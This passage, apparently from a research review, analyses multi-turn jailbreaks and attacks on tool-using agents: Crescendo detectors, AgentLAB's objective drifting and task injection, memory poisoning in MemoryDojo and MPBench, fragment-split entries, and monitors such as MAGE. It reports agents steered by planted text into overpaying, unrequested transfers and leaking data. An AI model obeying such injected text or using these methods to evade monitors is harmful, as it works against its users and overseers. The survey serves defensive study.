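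The researchers work for a security company, Zscaler, and compiled the test themselves, partly from synthetic conversations. Their results also show that access to the whole conversation is not enough. Llama 3.3 70B caught 36.2 per cent of the jailbreaks when it read only the last few turns, and 37.0 per cent when it examined the full conversation from three angles and took a majority vote. The specialised training seems to have made most of the difference.

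If one conversation in a thousand were a jailbreak, about one in 30 of the Zscaler detector's alarms would be correct. *SpecGuard* (2026), another conversation monitor, caught 96.9 per cent of jailbreaks on one English benchmark but also flagged 10.7 per cent of harmless conversations. At the same jailbreak rate, about one in 110 of its alarms would be correct.

Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, found a detector for which more context made things worse. GradSafe, designed for single messages, examines how the model's internal weights would have to change to make a compliant answer more likely. That set of changes is called a gradient. GradSafe's score for a text x is

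$$S(x) = \cos\left(\nabla_\theta L(x),\ g_{\text{unsafe}}\right)$$

L(x) measures how unlikely the model is to begin a compliant answer to x, and θ stands for the weights that best separate safe from unsafe requests. The reference g is the average gradient for known unsafe requests. The score is near 1 when the two gradients point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated.

Sheta and colleagues applied GradSafe to each user message separately, to windows of three messages, and to all the user's messages joined together. They report AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation, and is 0.5 for random guessing.

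| Model, attacks and harmless conversations | Single messages | Three-message windows | All messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, human-written attacks, synthetic chats | – | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, human-written attacks, real chats | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, successful Crescendo attacks, real chats | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, human-written attacks, real chats | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

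The synthetic chats were polished exchanges about topics such as cooking and travel. An alarm threshold set using them wrongly flagged 8.7 per cent of those chats but 90.9 per cent of the real ones, which included role-play, emotional passages and text that looked like an attack. The detector, when used with three-message windows, did worse than guessing against successful Crescendo attacks, because the attacker's polite questions scored lower than ordinary people's conversations.

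The researchers' explanation is that harmless messages add unrelated changes to the gradient, which drown out the few unsafe ones. But that doesn't fit the result for Qwen, where reading everything worked slightly better. GradSafe also reads only the user's messages, while in Crescendo the harmful content typically appears in the model's replies.

*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) describes a different detector that improved with more context. Adding the user's earlier messages to the current one cut its false alarms from 51.2 to 22.0 per cent and its missed attacks from 6.3 to 4.2 per cent. Whether history helps therefore depends on how a detector uses it, and a defender would have to test this on real conversations from the system being defended.

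Conversation length can make a detector look better than it is. Ozmen and Majumdar tried to distinguish successful Crescendo attacks from failed ones by the path each conversation took through semantic space. They reached an AUC of 0.99, mainly because successful attacks stopped early while failed ones used all eight turns. When they cut every conversation to six turns, the AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. They did not include ordinary users, so they could not measure a false-alarm rate for them.

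### A guaranteed detection rate

Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Conf-Guard*, offer a statistical guarantee in place of a measured rate. Their system keeps a running safety score and ends the conversation when the score falls to a threshold. The operator collects example attacks, marks when each one becomes unsafe, and sets the threshold so that the system stops enough of them in time. For a new attack, it then holds that

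$$P(\tau \le \tau_*) \ge \gamma$$

where τ is the turn at which the system stops the conversation, τ* is the last turn at which stopping is still in time, and γ is the success rate the operator wants. With 199 example attacks and γ = 0.95, the threshold has to stop at least 190 of them.

The guarantee holds only if the new attack could just as well have been one of the examples. It still holds when attackers adapt within a conversation, as long as the attackers in the examples did too. But if attackers study the detector and switch to a new method, the examples no longer represent their attacks. Measured fault rates have the same weakness. The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms, since a system that ended every conversation immediately would satisfy it.

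An attacker can also work across several conversations. Li and colleagues describe methods that put harmless-looking parts of a request into separate sessions and combine the answers elsewhere. A monitor would have to link those sessions, because no single one contains enough evidence. Li and colleagues analysed these methods only on paper because they found no implementations suitable for a controlled test.

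### A fresh session as recovery

Crescendo changes only the text of the conversation. The model's weights stay the same, so if the system keeps no memory, a new session starts as it would have without the attack. Castro and Liskov had to reboot a server and check its data to return it to a clean state, meaning a copy of its program and data known to be free of the attacker's changes. A chatbot without memory returns to a clean state whenever someone opens a new conversation, even if nobody noticed the attack.

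Russinovich and colleagues did not test such a reset, but they note that systems without a conversation history may be more resilient. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025) makes the same point about systems that can take in only a little text at a time. The LLaMA-2 experiment also suggests that less history may make a system more resilient, since removing one early question was enough to make compliance unlikely.

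A fresh session doesn't repair the weakness, though. The user who carried out the attack can open a new conversation and repeat it in three or four turns, much as an intruder who needs only a second to break in can retake a server after each reboot. Ending sessions on a schedule would help little, because they would have to be too short for most ordinary uses. Nor does a reset take back what the model has already written or, in the case of an agent with tools, what it has done. (The AgentLAB benchmark tests how far an attacker can gradually shift such an agent's objective.)

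Crescendo on its own gives little reason to plan for a mobile adversary. The attacker influences one conversation for a few minutes, and the published tests don't show the effect carrying over into another. But if the agent writes to persistent memory before the session ends, for instance through an automatic summary, new sessions can load the effect, and closing the original conversation no longer removes it. MemoryDojo follows a single poisoned observation as it persists across sessions.

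## AgentLAB and the gradual shifting of an agent's objective

Crescendo produces harmful text, but an agent with tools can also spend money and send or delete files. An attacker may be able to steer such an agent through the web pages and emails it reads, without talking to it. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) is a benchmark for multi-step attacks on agents. It has 644 test cases in 28 simulated environments, including an online shop, a bank and an office with email and shared files. Each case defines a malicious task, and an attack counts as successful only if the agent completes the whole task.

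The benchmark covers five types of attack:

- Intent hijacking: a user talks the agent into a harmful task over several turns, much as in Crescendo.
- Tool chaining: a user asks for a series of actions that each look harmless but together do harm.
- Objective drifting: text in the environment shifts what the agent is trying to achieve.
- Task injection: text in the environment adds a malicious task to the one the user set.
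- Memory poisoning: text in the environment leads the agent to store false preferences for later sessions.

Intent hijacking and tool chaining require a malicious user. The other three attacks work against an honest user, because the attacker only needs to control some of what the agent reads. Language models ran all five attacks automatically and adapted them to the agent's behaviour.

### A shopping agent that pays too much

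The objective-drifting tests use an online shopping agent instructed to prefer lower prices. The attacker can't change those instructions and can only add text favouring something else, such as quality or a particular brand, to product descriptions and search results. The agent reads more of this text as it browses.

In one example, a user wants a T-shirt in a large size for less than $70. In the unaltered shop, the agent paid $13.71, the lowest price it had seen. In the altered shop, it saw the same range of prices and paid $49.99. Jiang and colleagues score the first purchase 1.0 for frugality and the second 0.22. They don't print a formula, but both scores fit

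$$f = \frac{p_{\max} - p}{p_{\max} - p_{\min}}$$

where p is the price paid and the other two are the highest and lowest prices the agent saw. The highest was $59.99, so the second score is 10.00 / 46.28 ≈ 0.22.

The user still receives a shirt in the right size for less than $70, so the receipt looks normal. Jiang and colleagues could see the drift because they could compare the run with one in the unaltered shop. A real user rarely has such a comparison, and would need to check the purchase against the original instruction and the cheaper shirts on offer. The office with the purchasing assistant had the same difficulty.

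Some of the added text was subtle, but some openly contradicted the user's instruction to save money. Jiang and colleagues don't report separate success rates for the two kinds, so their rates for objective drifting mix gradual persuasion with plain commands.

### Results for six models

The table gives the attack success rates. The last row shows the maximum number of turns the attacker could use.

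| Model | Intent hijacking | Tool chaining | Objective drifting | Task injection | Memory poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 78.1% | 96.3% | 92.2% | 93.1% | 48.0% |
| Llama-3.1 | 53.3% | 90.4% | 67.4% | 86.6% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 74.0% | 94.1% | 79.2% | 79.9% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 59.8% | 94.6% | 73.7% | 21.5% | 51.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46.2% | 95.9% | 15.8% | 43.1% | 67.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27.2% | 73.3% | 5.3% | 0.0% | 38.8% |
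| Turn limit | 7 | 20 | 15 | 5 | 12 |

The objective-drifting attack worked on GPT-5.1 in 73.7 per cent of cases, on Gemini 3 Flash in 15.8 per cent and on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 5.3 per cent, although all three models date from late 2025. These rates are consistent with 14, three and one successes out of 19, so the number of cases may be small, but the gap between GPT-5.1 and the other two is too large to attribute to chance.

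Gemini and Claude resisted objective drifting better than memory poisoning, which succeeded about four times as often on Gemini (67.3 per cent) and seven times as often on Claude (38.8 per cent). Some of the memory-poisoning rates may be too high, however. Jiang and colleagues confirmed that GPT-5.1 consistently refused the malicious tasks, but they report no success rates for agents with clean memories, so Gemini might have carried out some of the tasks without any poisoning.

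The paper's overall figure for GPT-5.1, 69.9 per cent, also looks wrong. Each of the other five models' overall figures is the average of that model's five rates, but GPT-5.1's five rates average 60.2 per cent.

All of these models now have successors, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, which appear among the 2026 models cited in *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour. Later researchers have rerun parts of AgentLAB, but apparently not objective drifting on newer models. *ROPE* (2026) reran task injection and found success rates of 71.0 per cent on GPT-4o-mini, 69.8 per cent on Qwen3-235B and 28.7 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Flash, all of them older than GPT-5.1. (With its own defence, the rate fell to zero on all three.)

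More recently, *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve frontier models with a different set of attacks. The most damaging worked through stored state or over a long series of steps. Agents that stayed safe often hadn't recognised the attack. So the general problem remained in mid-2026, but nobody seems to have published how far the 73.7 per cent has fallen.

### Several steps against one

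Task injection is a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The usual version puts the whole malicious task into one message. AgentLAB's version leads the agent to the malicious task through intermediate actions that seem to be part of the user's task.

Against GPT-5.1, the single message succeeded in 2.08 per cent of cases and the multi-step attack in 21.5 per cent. The success rate also rose from 50.7 to 86.8 per cent against Llama and from 62.5 to 79.9 per cent against GPT-4o, but only from 41.0 to 43.1 per cent against Gemini. Neither attack succeeded against Claude. A low success rate for single injections, like the one against GPT-5.1, is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe from an attacker who uses many steps, though Claude's result shows that a model can resist both attacks.

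The additional steps may not have caused the difference, because the single message followed a fixed, well-known template while the multi-step attack adapted to each agent. Jiang and colleagues varied the two factors separately on GPT-4o and Qwen-3, and concluded that the number of turns mattered more than the amount of adaptation. A later experiment by an overlapping group suggests the opposite. In *MAGE*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used the same attack on GPT-4o-mini, and it succeeded in 46.4 per cent of cases with one round of refinement and 98.2 per cent with five. As with multi-turn escalation, part of the apparent effect of small steps probably comes from repeated attempts.

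### How well the attacks stayed hidden

Jiang and colleagues tested two simple defences against objective drifting and memory poisoning. One was a text classifier, a small model trained to recognise malicious instructions in the data that tools return. The other repeated the user's request to the agent at every step.

| Model | Drifting, no defence | Drifting, classifier | Drifting, request repeated | Memory, no defence | Memory, classifier | Memory, request repeated |
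|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 92.2% | 25.3% | 69.0% | 48.0% | 41.2% | 32.4% |
| Llama-3.1 | 67.4% | 19.8% | 37.9% | 34.6% | 30.9% | 24.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.2% | 13.3% | 51.7% | 63.3% | 31.6% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.7% | 7.8% | 31.0% | 51.3% | 38.5% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.8% | 15.8% | 10.3% | 67.3% | 55.1% | 43.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.3% | 5.3% | 0.0% | 38.8% | 32.7% | 8.1% |

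On GPT-5.1, the classifier cut the success rate of objective drifting from 73.7 to 7.8 per cent, but that of memory poisoning only from 51.3 to 38.5 per cent. It could recognise most of the text that causes objective drifting by checking each piece separately, even though the resulting change in behaviour may be gradual. A defender could therefore stop most of these attacks on GPT-5.1 without tracking changes over time.

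The memory attacks were harder to catch partly because Jiang and colleagues used only false entries that another model had already judged hard to spot. These entries read like ordinary notes about a user's habits. In one case, an agent that had stored such notes later published a file line by line, including a line with a social security number. The wording of the notes gave a classifier little to detect, because the harm came from combining them with a later request. *A-MemGuard* (2025) cites an earlier benchmark, from 2024, in which even advanced detectors built on language models missed 66 per cent of poisoned memory entries.

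The classifier made no difference to objective drifting on Gemini or Claude, probably because these models already ignored the crude text and the few attacks that got past them also got past the classifier. If so, the classifier's large effect on GPT-5.1 is better evidence of how it handles crude attacks than of how it handles subtle ones. *AgentDrift* (2026), a collection of 12,536 recorded agent runs, supports this reading. A detector that used only surface features caught 88.0 per cent of complete hijacks, but 8.2 per cent of partial ones and 23.1 per cent of those that took effect after a delay.

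A classifier may also stop an agent from completing ordinary tasks. The table of defences in *AgentLAB* gives only attack success rates, but Wang and colleagues tested a similar classifier on other agents and found a drop in task completion that few operators would accept. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 62.2 to 24.3 per cent with GPT-4o-mini, and from 86.5 to 24.3 per cent with Qwen3.

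Repeating the request did better than the classifier against memory poisoning on every model except GPT-4o. It cut the rate on Claude from 38.8 to 8.1 per cent. This defence reminds the agent of its original goal and doesn't look for hostile text, so its success suggests that these attacks work partly because the goal loses influence as other material accumulates.

### Slow in steps, not in months

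*AgentLAB*'s summary for general readers at ICML, a machine-learning conference, describes the attacks as slow, which they are compared with a single message. But the attacker had at most 15 turns for objective drifting and 12 for memory poisoning, and an agent can complete that many in minutes. Wang and colleagues timed ten undefended task-injection runs, which averaged about ten turns and took just under 14 minutes each.

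Because the runs are short, a monitor that compares an agent's behaviour from week to week would detect a sudden change, if it detected any, rather than a gradual one. We also can't tell from such short runs whether an attacker could spread the same influence over months, during which the agent might forget it, the operator might change the model or the shop might rewrite its pages.

The effects also differ in how long they could last. In the objective-drifting tests, the attacker changes the shop's pages rather than the agent, so a new session starts from the agent's original instructions. But the agent will read the altered pages again on its next visit, so restarting agents on a schedule wouldn't help. Memory poisoning changes the agent's stored data, and the false entry remains until something removes it. AgentLAB tests whether such an entry works in a later session but, unlike MemoryDojo,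 doesn't trace its effects over a long series of sessions.

### A second memory for security

MAGE, which Wang and colleagues have since renamed ShadowMem, is a defence designed for attacks that cannot be detected from any single step. They borrowed the idea from the shadow stack, a protected second copy of the addresses where a program resumes after each subroutine. If an intruder overwrites the first copy, the two copies no longer match.

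In MAGE, the second copy is a set of security notes, separate from the agent's own memory. A small language model plays two roles, memory manager and judge. At each turn, the agent proposes an action a. Before it can go ahead, the memory manager M rewrites the notes m using the previous step s, which consists of the last action, its result and any new instruction from the user. The judge J then reads the notes and the proposed action, and returns a decision d and a reason e:

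$$m_t = M(m_{t-1}, s_{t-1})$$

$$d_t, e_t = J(a_t \mid m_t)$$

If the judge rejects the action, the agent stops and a human operator sees the reason. The notes record what the user wants, possible security concerns and any resemblance to known attacks. Short notes also save money, because if the judge reread the whole history at every turn, the total cost would grow with the square of the number of turns.

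Wang and colleagues trained both roles by rewarding good decisions. The memory manager's reward also includes later decisions that depend on its notes:

$$R(m_t) = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, \mathbb{1}[d_k = d_k^*]$$

The bracket is 1 if the decision at turn k was correct and 0 otherwise, T is the last turn, and γ sets the weight of later decisions. For tool chaining, γ between 0.25 and 0.5 worked best. At 0.25, a correct decision five turns later counts about a thousandth as much as an immediate one, so training barely rewards the memory manager for keeping a detail that becomes important only much later. Setting γ close to 1 would increase that reward, but it made training unstable and the results worse.

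Within its tests, MAGE did well:

| Attack and agent | Success without MAGE | Success with MAGE | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with MAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool chaining, GPT-5.1 | 100.0% | 8.3% | 100.0%, 94.4% |
| Task injection, GPT-4o-mini | 98.2% | 0.0% | 62.2%, 59.5% |
| Task injection, Llama 3.3 | 92.9% | 0.0% | 75.7%, 73.0% |
| Task injection, Qwen3 | 92.9% | 0.0% | 86.5%, 86.5% |

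The notes seem to help the defence. A trained judge that read the full history of a tool-chaining attack, without notes, blocked more legitimate work and let through 16.7 per cent of attacks, against 8.3 per cent when notes were used. But the sample seems to have been small. The attack success rates in this comparison all fit multiples of one in 24, so the difference would be two attacks. The defence also worked reasonably well against a type of attack it had not seen in training, letting through 5.7 per cent of multi-step injections.

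Wang and colleagues then let a strong attacker model read both the judge's reasons and the security notes. Tool chaining succeeded in 25.0 per cent of cases, while task injection stayed at zero. In tool chaining the attacker is the user, and can supply a false background story that nothing in the record contradicts. In task injection the notes contain the user's honest request, so a diversion from it stands out however the attacker words it. Unlike the shadow stack, the notes are not truly isolated from the attacker, because MAGE writes them from material that the attacker may have influenced.

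MAGE is less relevant to induced drift than these results suggest. Wang and colleagues leave memory poisoning and goal drift to future work, so they have not tested MAGE on the two AgentLAB attacks that come closest to a lasting or gradual change. Their longest attack had 24 turns. The notes also start empty with each new task, so a warning written when an agent read a hostile email would be gone by the time the false memory took effect in another session.

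MAGE also tends to step in only when the harmful action occurs, on average within a tenth of a turn. That works when an agent is sending a confidential file to an outsider. But buying a T-shirt for $49.99 is normal for a shopping agent, so the judge could object only if the notes still contained both the instruction to prefer low prices and the cheaper offers the agent had seen.

Two other defences address part of this problem. Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, trained a guard model that predicts where a run is heading before it judges the next action. Across AgentLAB, it cut the attack success rate from 28.8 to 8.8 per cent, compared with 12.3 per cent for the best rival. They report only this combined rate, which could hide a weak result on objective drifting. *DriftGuard* (2026) targets memory directly. Its detector learns from paired replays that test how a stored entry affects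 the agent's behaviour. That seems better suited to entries that read like harmless preferences, since their wording reveals little.

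## MemoryDojo and the later life of one poisoned observation

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tests how long a false memory entry can keep affecting an agent's work by showing the agent one hostile text and then giving it ordinary tasks.

The MemoryDojo benchmark has 155 trajectories. Each is a series of separate sessions that share one persistent memory, and in each session the agent carries out one task in a simulated office, bank, travel service or Slack workspace. In the main tests, the experimenters added hostile text to a single tool result in the first session, and the attacker did nothing more. Every later session started with an empty conversation, so the text could affect it only through memory.

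The attacker's goals were easy to check, such as getting the agent to transfer $10 to a particular account in the bank or recommend a particular hotel in the travel service. Each of 93 trajectories takes all its tasks from one setting and has 3 to 35 sessions. Another 31 mix the four settings over 5 to 60 sessions. The last 31 repeat the mixed tasks, but the agent's memory already holds about 48 harmless conversations when they begin.

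### Written, retrieved, acted upon

Yang and colleagues divide the life of the hostile text into three stages. It counts as written if a language-model judge finds it in the store after the first session, whether complete, reworded or only in part. It counts as retrieved in a later session if at least one entry that carries it is placed before the agent. It counts as acted upon if the agent then carries out the attacker's goal. Over all later sessions,

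$$P(\text{goal recurs}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{acted upon} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

The table shows results for trajectories in one setting, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the model. All columns except the last are for text that the experimenters had not tuned.

| Memory system | What it keeps | Written | Retrieved | Acted upon once retrieved | Goal recurred | Goal recurred, tuned text |
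|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Memora | Facts linked to fuller records | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% | 29.8% |
| Letta | A core that is always in view, plus an archive | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | Short extracted facts | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Graphiti | A graph of people, things and relations | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% | 9.3% |

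The attacker's goal recurred in 7.8 to 21.0 per cent of later tasks. In four of the systems, agents acted on the poisoned text about a quarter of the times it was retrieved, so most of the difference between those four comes from how often they retrieved it. Graphiti saved the text almost every time, but it stores whole sessions and returns only short facts about relations, which often left the text out. Mem0 failed to save the text more often, possibly because it uses a language model to condense each session into facts before saving anything.

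Tuning the text to each memory system made it more effective in all five. The largest change was in Letta, where the share of retrievals the agent acted on rose from 23.6 to 64.1 per cent. The tuned text also worked on three other models, though unevenly. The goal recurred in 30 to 49 per cent of later tasks with Memora, depending on the model, and in 0.3 to 9.3 per cent with Graphiti.

The attack was partly hidden. In the first session, with the untuned text in full view, the agent carried out the goal in only 21 to 25 per cent of runs. In the other runs, a monitor of the agent's actions would have had nothing to detect, although the text was usually in memory by then. A $10 transfer that nobody requested is conspicuous when it happens, but Yang and colleagues did not test whether any monitor would catch it.

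### The original entry and its copies

Hostile text stored in one session can reach a later one in two ways. Yang and colleagues call it persistence when the agent retrieves an entry from the first session, and propagation when it retrieves one that picked up the hostile content later. Propagation can happen when the agent retrieves the text, carries out the attacker's goal and saves a record of what it did. Reading an entry doesn't copy it, because the benchmark leaves retrieved entries out of new session records.

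With untuned text, 60 to 82 per cent of the sessions that retrieved hostile content retrieved only original entries, depending on the memory system. Another 13 to 32 per cent retrieved both original and later entries, and 1 to 8 per cent retrieved only later ones. With tuned text, later entries appeared in 37 to 63 per cent of the sessions that retrieved hostile content.

This makes cleaning up harder, because a defender who deletes the original entry may leave copies that look like records of the agent's own work. Restoring the whole store to its state before the first session would remove all the copies, but also everything useful the agent has learned since. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching entries can also make a hostile instruction look like established practice. Their evidence is correlational, since tuned text produced both more copies and more action.

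In the mixed trajectories, the goal recurred less often as sessions went by in four of the systems. In Letta it stayed at around 15 per cent of tasks even more than 30 sessions after the insertion, probably because the text had entered the core that the agent always sees. But an agent that handles 50 requests a day, like the one in Du's example, would finish the longest trajectory in little more than a day, so the experiment shows that the effect can last for dozens of tasks, but not that it lasts for months.

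### Why harmless memories weaken the attack

When the agent's memory already held about 48 harmless conversations, the goal recurred in only 0 to 5.3 per cent of later tasks. The fair comparison is with the mixed trajectories that had no such history, where the range was 2.7 to 14.3 per cent, because a text about banking matters less when most tasks are about something else. (Both sets of runs appear to have used tuned text. Without the history, Letta's rate of action on retrieved text in the attacker's chosen setting was 65.9 per cent, close to the tuned figure and far from the untuned one.)

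| Memory system | Retrieved, without and with history | Acted upon once retrieved, without and with history | Goal recurred, without and with history |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70.0%, 38.0% | 11.8%, 12.3% | 8.2%, 4.7% |
| Memora | 74.4%, 44.2% | 11.3%, 12.0% | 8.4%, 5.3% |
| Letta | 55.7%, 7.9% | 25.7%, 0.0% | 14.3%, 0.0% |
| Mem0 | 38.0%, 19.4% | 16.9%, 13.3% | 6.4%, 2.6% |
| Graphiti | 13.2%, 5.3% | 20.8%, 29.0% | 2.7%, 1.5% |

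The history hardly changed how often the systems wrote the text to memory. In A-MEM and Memora, it also made almost no difference to what the agent did after retrieving the text. The drop came from retrieval, because a memory system returns a limited number of entries, and the text is less likely to be among them when the store is fuller.

A-MEM saves one note per session and retrieves up to five. If each earlier conversation also produced one note, five notes picked at random would include the hostile one about 50 per cent of the time in the mixed trajectories without the history, and about 8 per cent of the time with it. The actual rates were higher, at 70 and 38 per cent, because A-MEM retrieves notes that resemble the request and some runs contained copies of the hostile note. For Letta, Yang and colleagues think the existing memories influenced what entered its core memory, so the hostile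 text rarely got a permanent place there.

The high rates in the first table are therefore partly due to the nearly empty store. A-MEM held five notes or fewer in about 58 per cent of the later sessions in those trajectories, so it could return all of them. When the experimenters inserted tuned text halfway through instead, the goal recurred less often in four of the five systems. The rate fell from 46.3 to 6.7 per cent in Letta but rose from 21.0 to 25.0 per cent in Mem0.

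*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) also reports that legitimate memories already in the store make attacks much less effective. An agent may therefore be easiest to poison when it is new or has just had its memory wiped. Scheduled recovery that clears the store could make later attacks easier, because it removes harmless entries along with hostile ones. However, *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found that harmless memories building up across tasks can gradually make an agent unsafe even without an attacker.

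Dilution also helps less if a single success is enough for the attacker, for example when each success is a payment to them. With Memora and a full history, the goal recurred in 5.3 per cent of later tasks, but at least once in 45.2 per cent of runs, which had about 21 later tasks on average.

An earlier experiment seems to show that dilution can fail. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) gave a data-analysis agent running GPT-4o a store of 110 records of past tasks, ten of which recommended unsafe shortcuts such as skipping checks. Over 12 ordinary requests, the agent retrieved 48 records, and 23 of them were bad. The bad records made up 9 per cent of the store but 48 per cent of the records retrieved, because retrieval depends on how closely a record resembles the request, not on how common such records are.

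But the hostile document supplied all 110 records, so the attacker also chose the harmless ones that the poisoned records competed with for retrieval. Srivastava and He describe the result as lasting behavioural drift, yet they measured only which records the agent retrieved. In MemoryDojo, most retrievals of untuned text did not lead to action, so the 48 per cent can't be read as a rate of bad behaviour.

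### Why other studies report higher rates

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark with 3,240 cases, and tested OpenClaw and a similar framework, Hermes, both running GPT-OSS-120B. They report an average attack success rate of 50.46 per cent, counting an attack as successful if the agent wrote the hostile content to memory. MemoryDojo's recurrence rate, by contrast, counts completed actions. The experimenters then made a related request in a second session, and on average 41.05 per cent of the successful writes were reflected in the agent's answer or action.

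The averages combine very different results for the two agents. With each type of attack weighted equally, about 5 per cent of attempts on OpenClaw passed both stages, compared with about 43 per cent on Hermes. Hermes saves material more freely and loads its whole persistent memory into the model's context at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves entries only when the agent searches for them. As with Letta's core, entries that are always in context don't have to compete for retrieval.

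MPBench tests only one later session, with a request chosen to relate to the entry. In several settings, the experimenters gave the agent the hostile material directly, labelled as external data, instead of letting it find the material through a tool. The results show which designs are easier to poison, but not how often an agent would repeat the behaviour over a long period of mixed work.

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied what they call sleeper memory poisoning, in which a document leads an assistant to save a false memory about its user that has no effect until a later conversation makes it relevant. They tested separately, on six models, whether these memories were saved, retrieved and used. GPT-5.5 saved up to 99.8 per cent of the false memories meant to change how the assistant talks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, when it managed its own memory, saved only 6.5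 per cent of those meant to change an agent's actions.

Once a false memory about actions was in the store, relevance mattered most. For related tasks, a separate model that selected memories retrieved it 94 to 98 per cent of the time, and the agent then used it in 60 to 89 per cent of cases. For unrelated tasks, the ranges fell to 13 to 18 per cent and 6 to 17 per cent. From the first document to the final action, the attack succeeded in 3 to 66 per cent of related tasks and at most 5 per cent of unrelated ones. (The abstract of *Hidden in Memory* on the ICML website gives 60 to 89 per cent as a share of successful writes, but the full paper counts only memories that were also retrieved.)

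The agents in this study acted on retrieved entries far more readily than MemoryDojo's did, probably in part because a false preference about where to upload files can seem a natural part of a related task, while a $10 transfer doesn't fit most banking requests. Pulipaka and colleagues observed that agents often used the false memory while still appearing to do what the user had asked. Such a subtle entry may be both harder to notice than MemoryDojo's goals and more likely to work.

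MemoryDojo also took attacks that had worked in its earlier tests and tried them on the public websites of ChatGPT, Claude and Kimi. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi did so in 22 of 25. Because the attacks were chosen for their earlier success, these results confirm that the problem exists in real products but show little about how often attacks in general would succeed.

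### Is the poisoning incremental?

The attacks so far are delayed rather than slow, because they need only one hostile document or tool result, even when the effect comes much later. Yang and colleagues inserted their text once and left repeated insertion to future work.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) points out that an earlier attack needed the agent to store the same content hundreds of times, which a memory system that removes duplicates would prevent. One type of attack in MPBench also relied on repeating a claim until a summary treated it as important. It led to a write in 45.1 per cent of cases on OpenClaw and 85.2 per cent on Hermes, but the repetition was within a single session's material.

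An attacker might instead use several entries that are harmless on their own but misleading together. The best measurements of this come from *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,227 cases run on ten models. In one example, three remarks made on separate occasions mention that a company has a second computing environment, that it is faster, and where to find it. Each could be an ordinary note, but an agent that combines them may send the company's software to the attacker.

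The table compares such cases with single false entries and with single entries that stay dormant until a particular situation arises. The percentages show how often the agent gave the answer the attacker wanted.

| Defence | One false entry | Several entries that mislead together | One dormant entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Check each entry before saving it | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
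| Give doubtful sources less weight at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Several defences combined | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

Checking each entry before saving it stopped about nine-tenths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded with a single false entry, but little more than half of those that used several. Filters that read one message at a time have a similar weakness in a Crescendo conversation. The check has to judge each entry before the full combination is in memory, and if it rejected every entry that could contribute to something harmful, the memory would be much less useful.

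Splitting the content also makes the attack harder, because the agent has to retrieve all the pieces together. With checks in place when entries were written, 38.6 per cent of the split attacks got all their pieces into the store but not into the same retrieval. When the pieces did appear together, 83.6 per cent of the attacks worked. Giving doubtful sources less weight helped a lot here but little against single entries, probably because losing one piece can break the combination. A store full of harmless entries should make joint retrieval even harder, but Gao and colleagues did not test a long history like the one in MemoryDojo.

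They did test whether the pieces really worked together, by removing entries and running the same request again. For two entries i and j, they calculated

$$\Omega_{ij} = \Delta_i + \Delta_j - \Delta_{ij}$$

where each Δ is the change in the response when they removed entry i, entry j or both. If the attack needs both entries, removing either one stops it, so the three changes are equal and Ω equals the whole effect. If the entries contribute independently, Ω is zero, and if either is enough alone, it is negative. The average was 0.176, while removing all the pieces changed the score by 0.478. So the entries did depend on each other, but only partly, and in many cases one of them may have done most of the work.

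Other evidence for split attacks is thinner. *MemIncept*, presented at ICML in 2026, reports that sets of ordinary-looking entries greatly outperformed single ones and were hard for both filters and people to spot. *ZoneClaw* (2026) tested one false claim divided into fragments on an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The attack worked in all 15 trials on the unprotected agent. It failed in all 15 when the memory system kept unverified claims in a separate zone and let them guide actions only after checking them against sources the attacker could not write to. The sample is small and covers only one task, but the results suggest that a defence can work without recognising the fragments as hostile.

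Together, these experiments are fairly good evidence that attackers can split memory poisoning into harmless-looking pieces, at least in the laboratory, but weaker evidence for induced drift. In the split attacks, the attacker inserts the pieces in stages, but the agent's behaviour can change suddenly once it retrieves the last piece it needs. The purchasing assistant's limit, by contrast, rose a little every week, and each new value became the starting point for the next. None of the experiments measures a series of hostile entries that each shift an agent's behaviour slightly, or spaces the entries over weeks.

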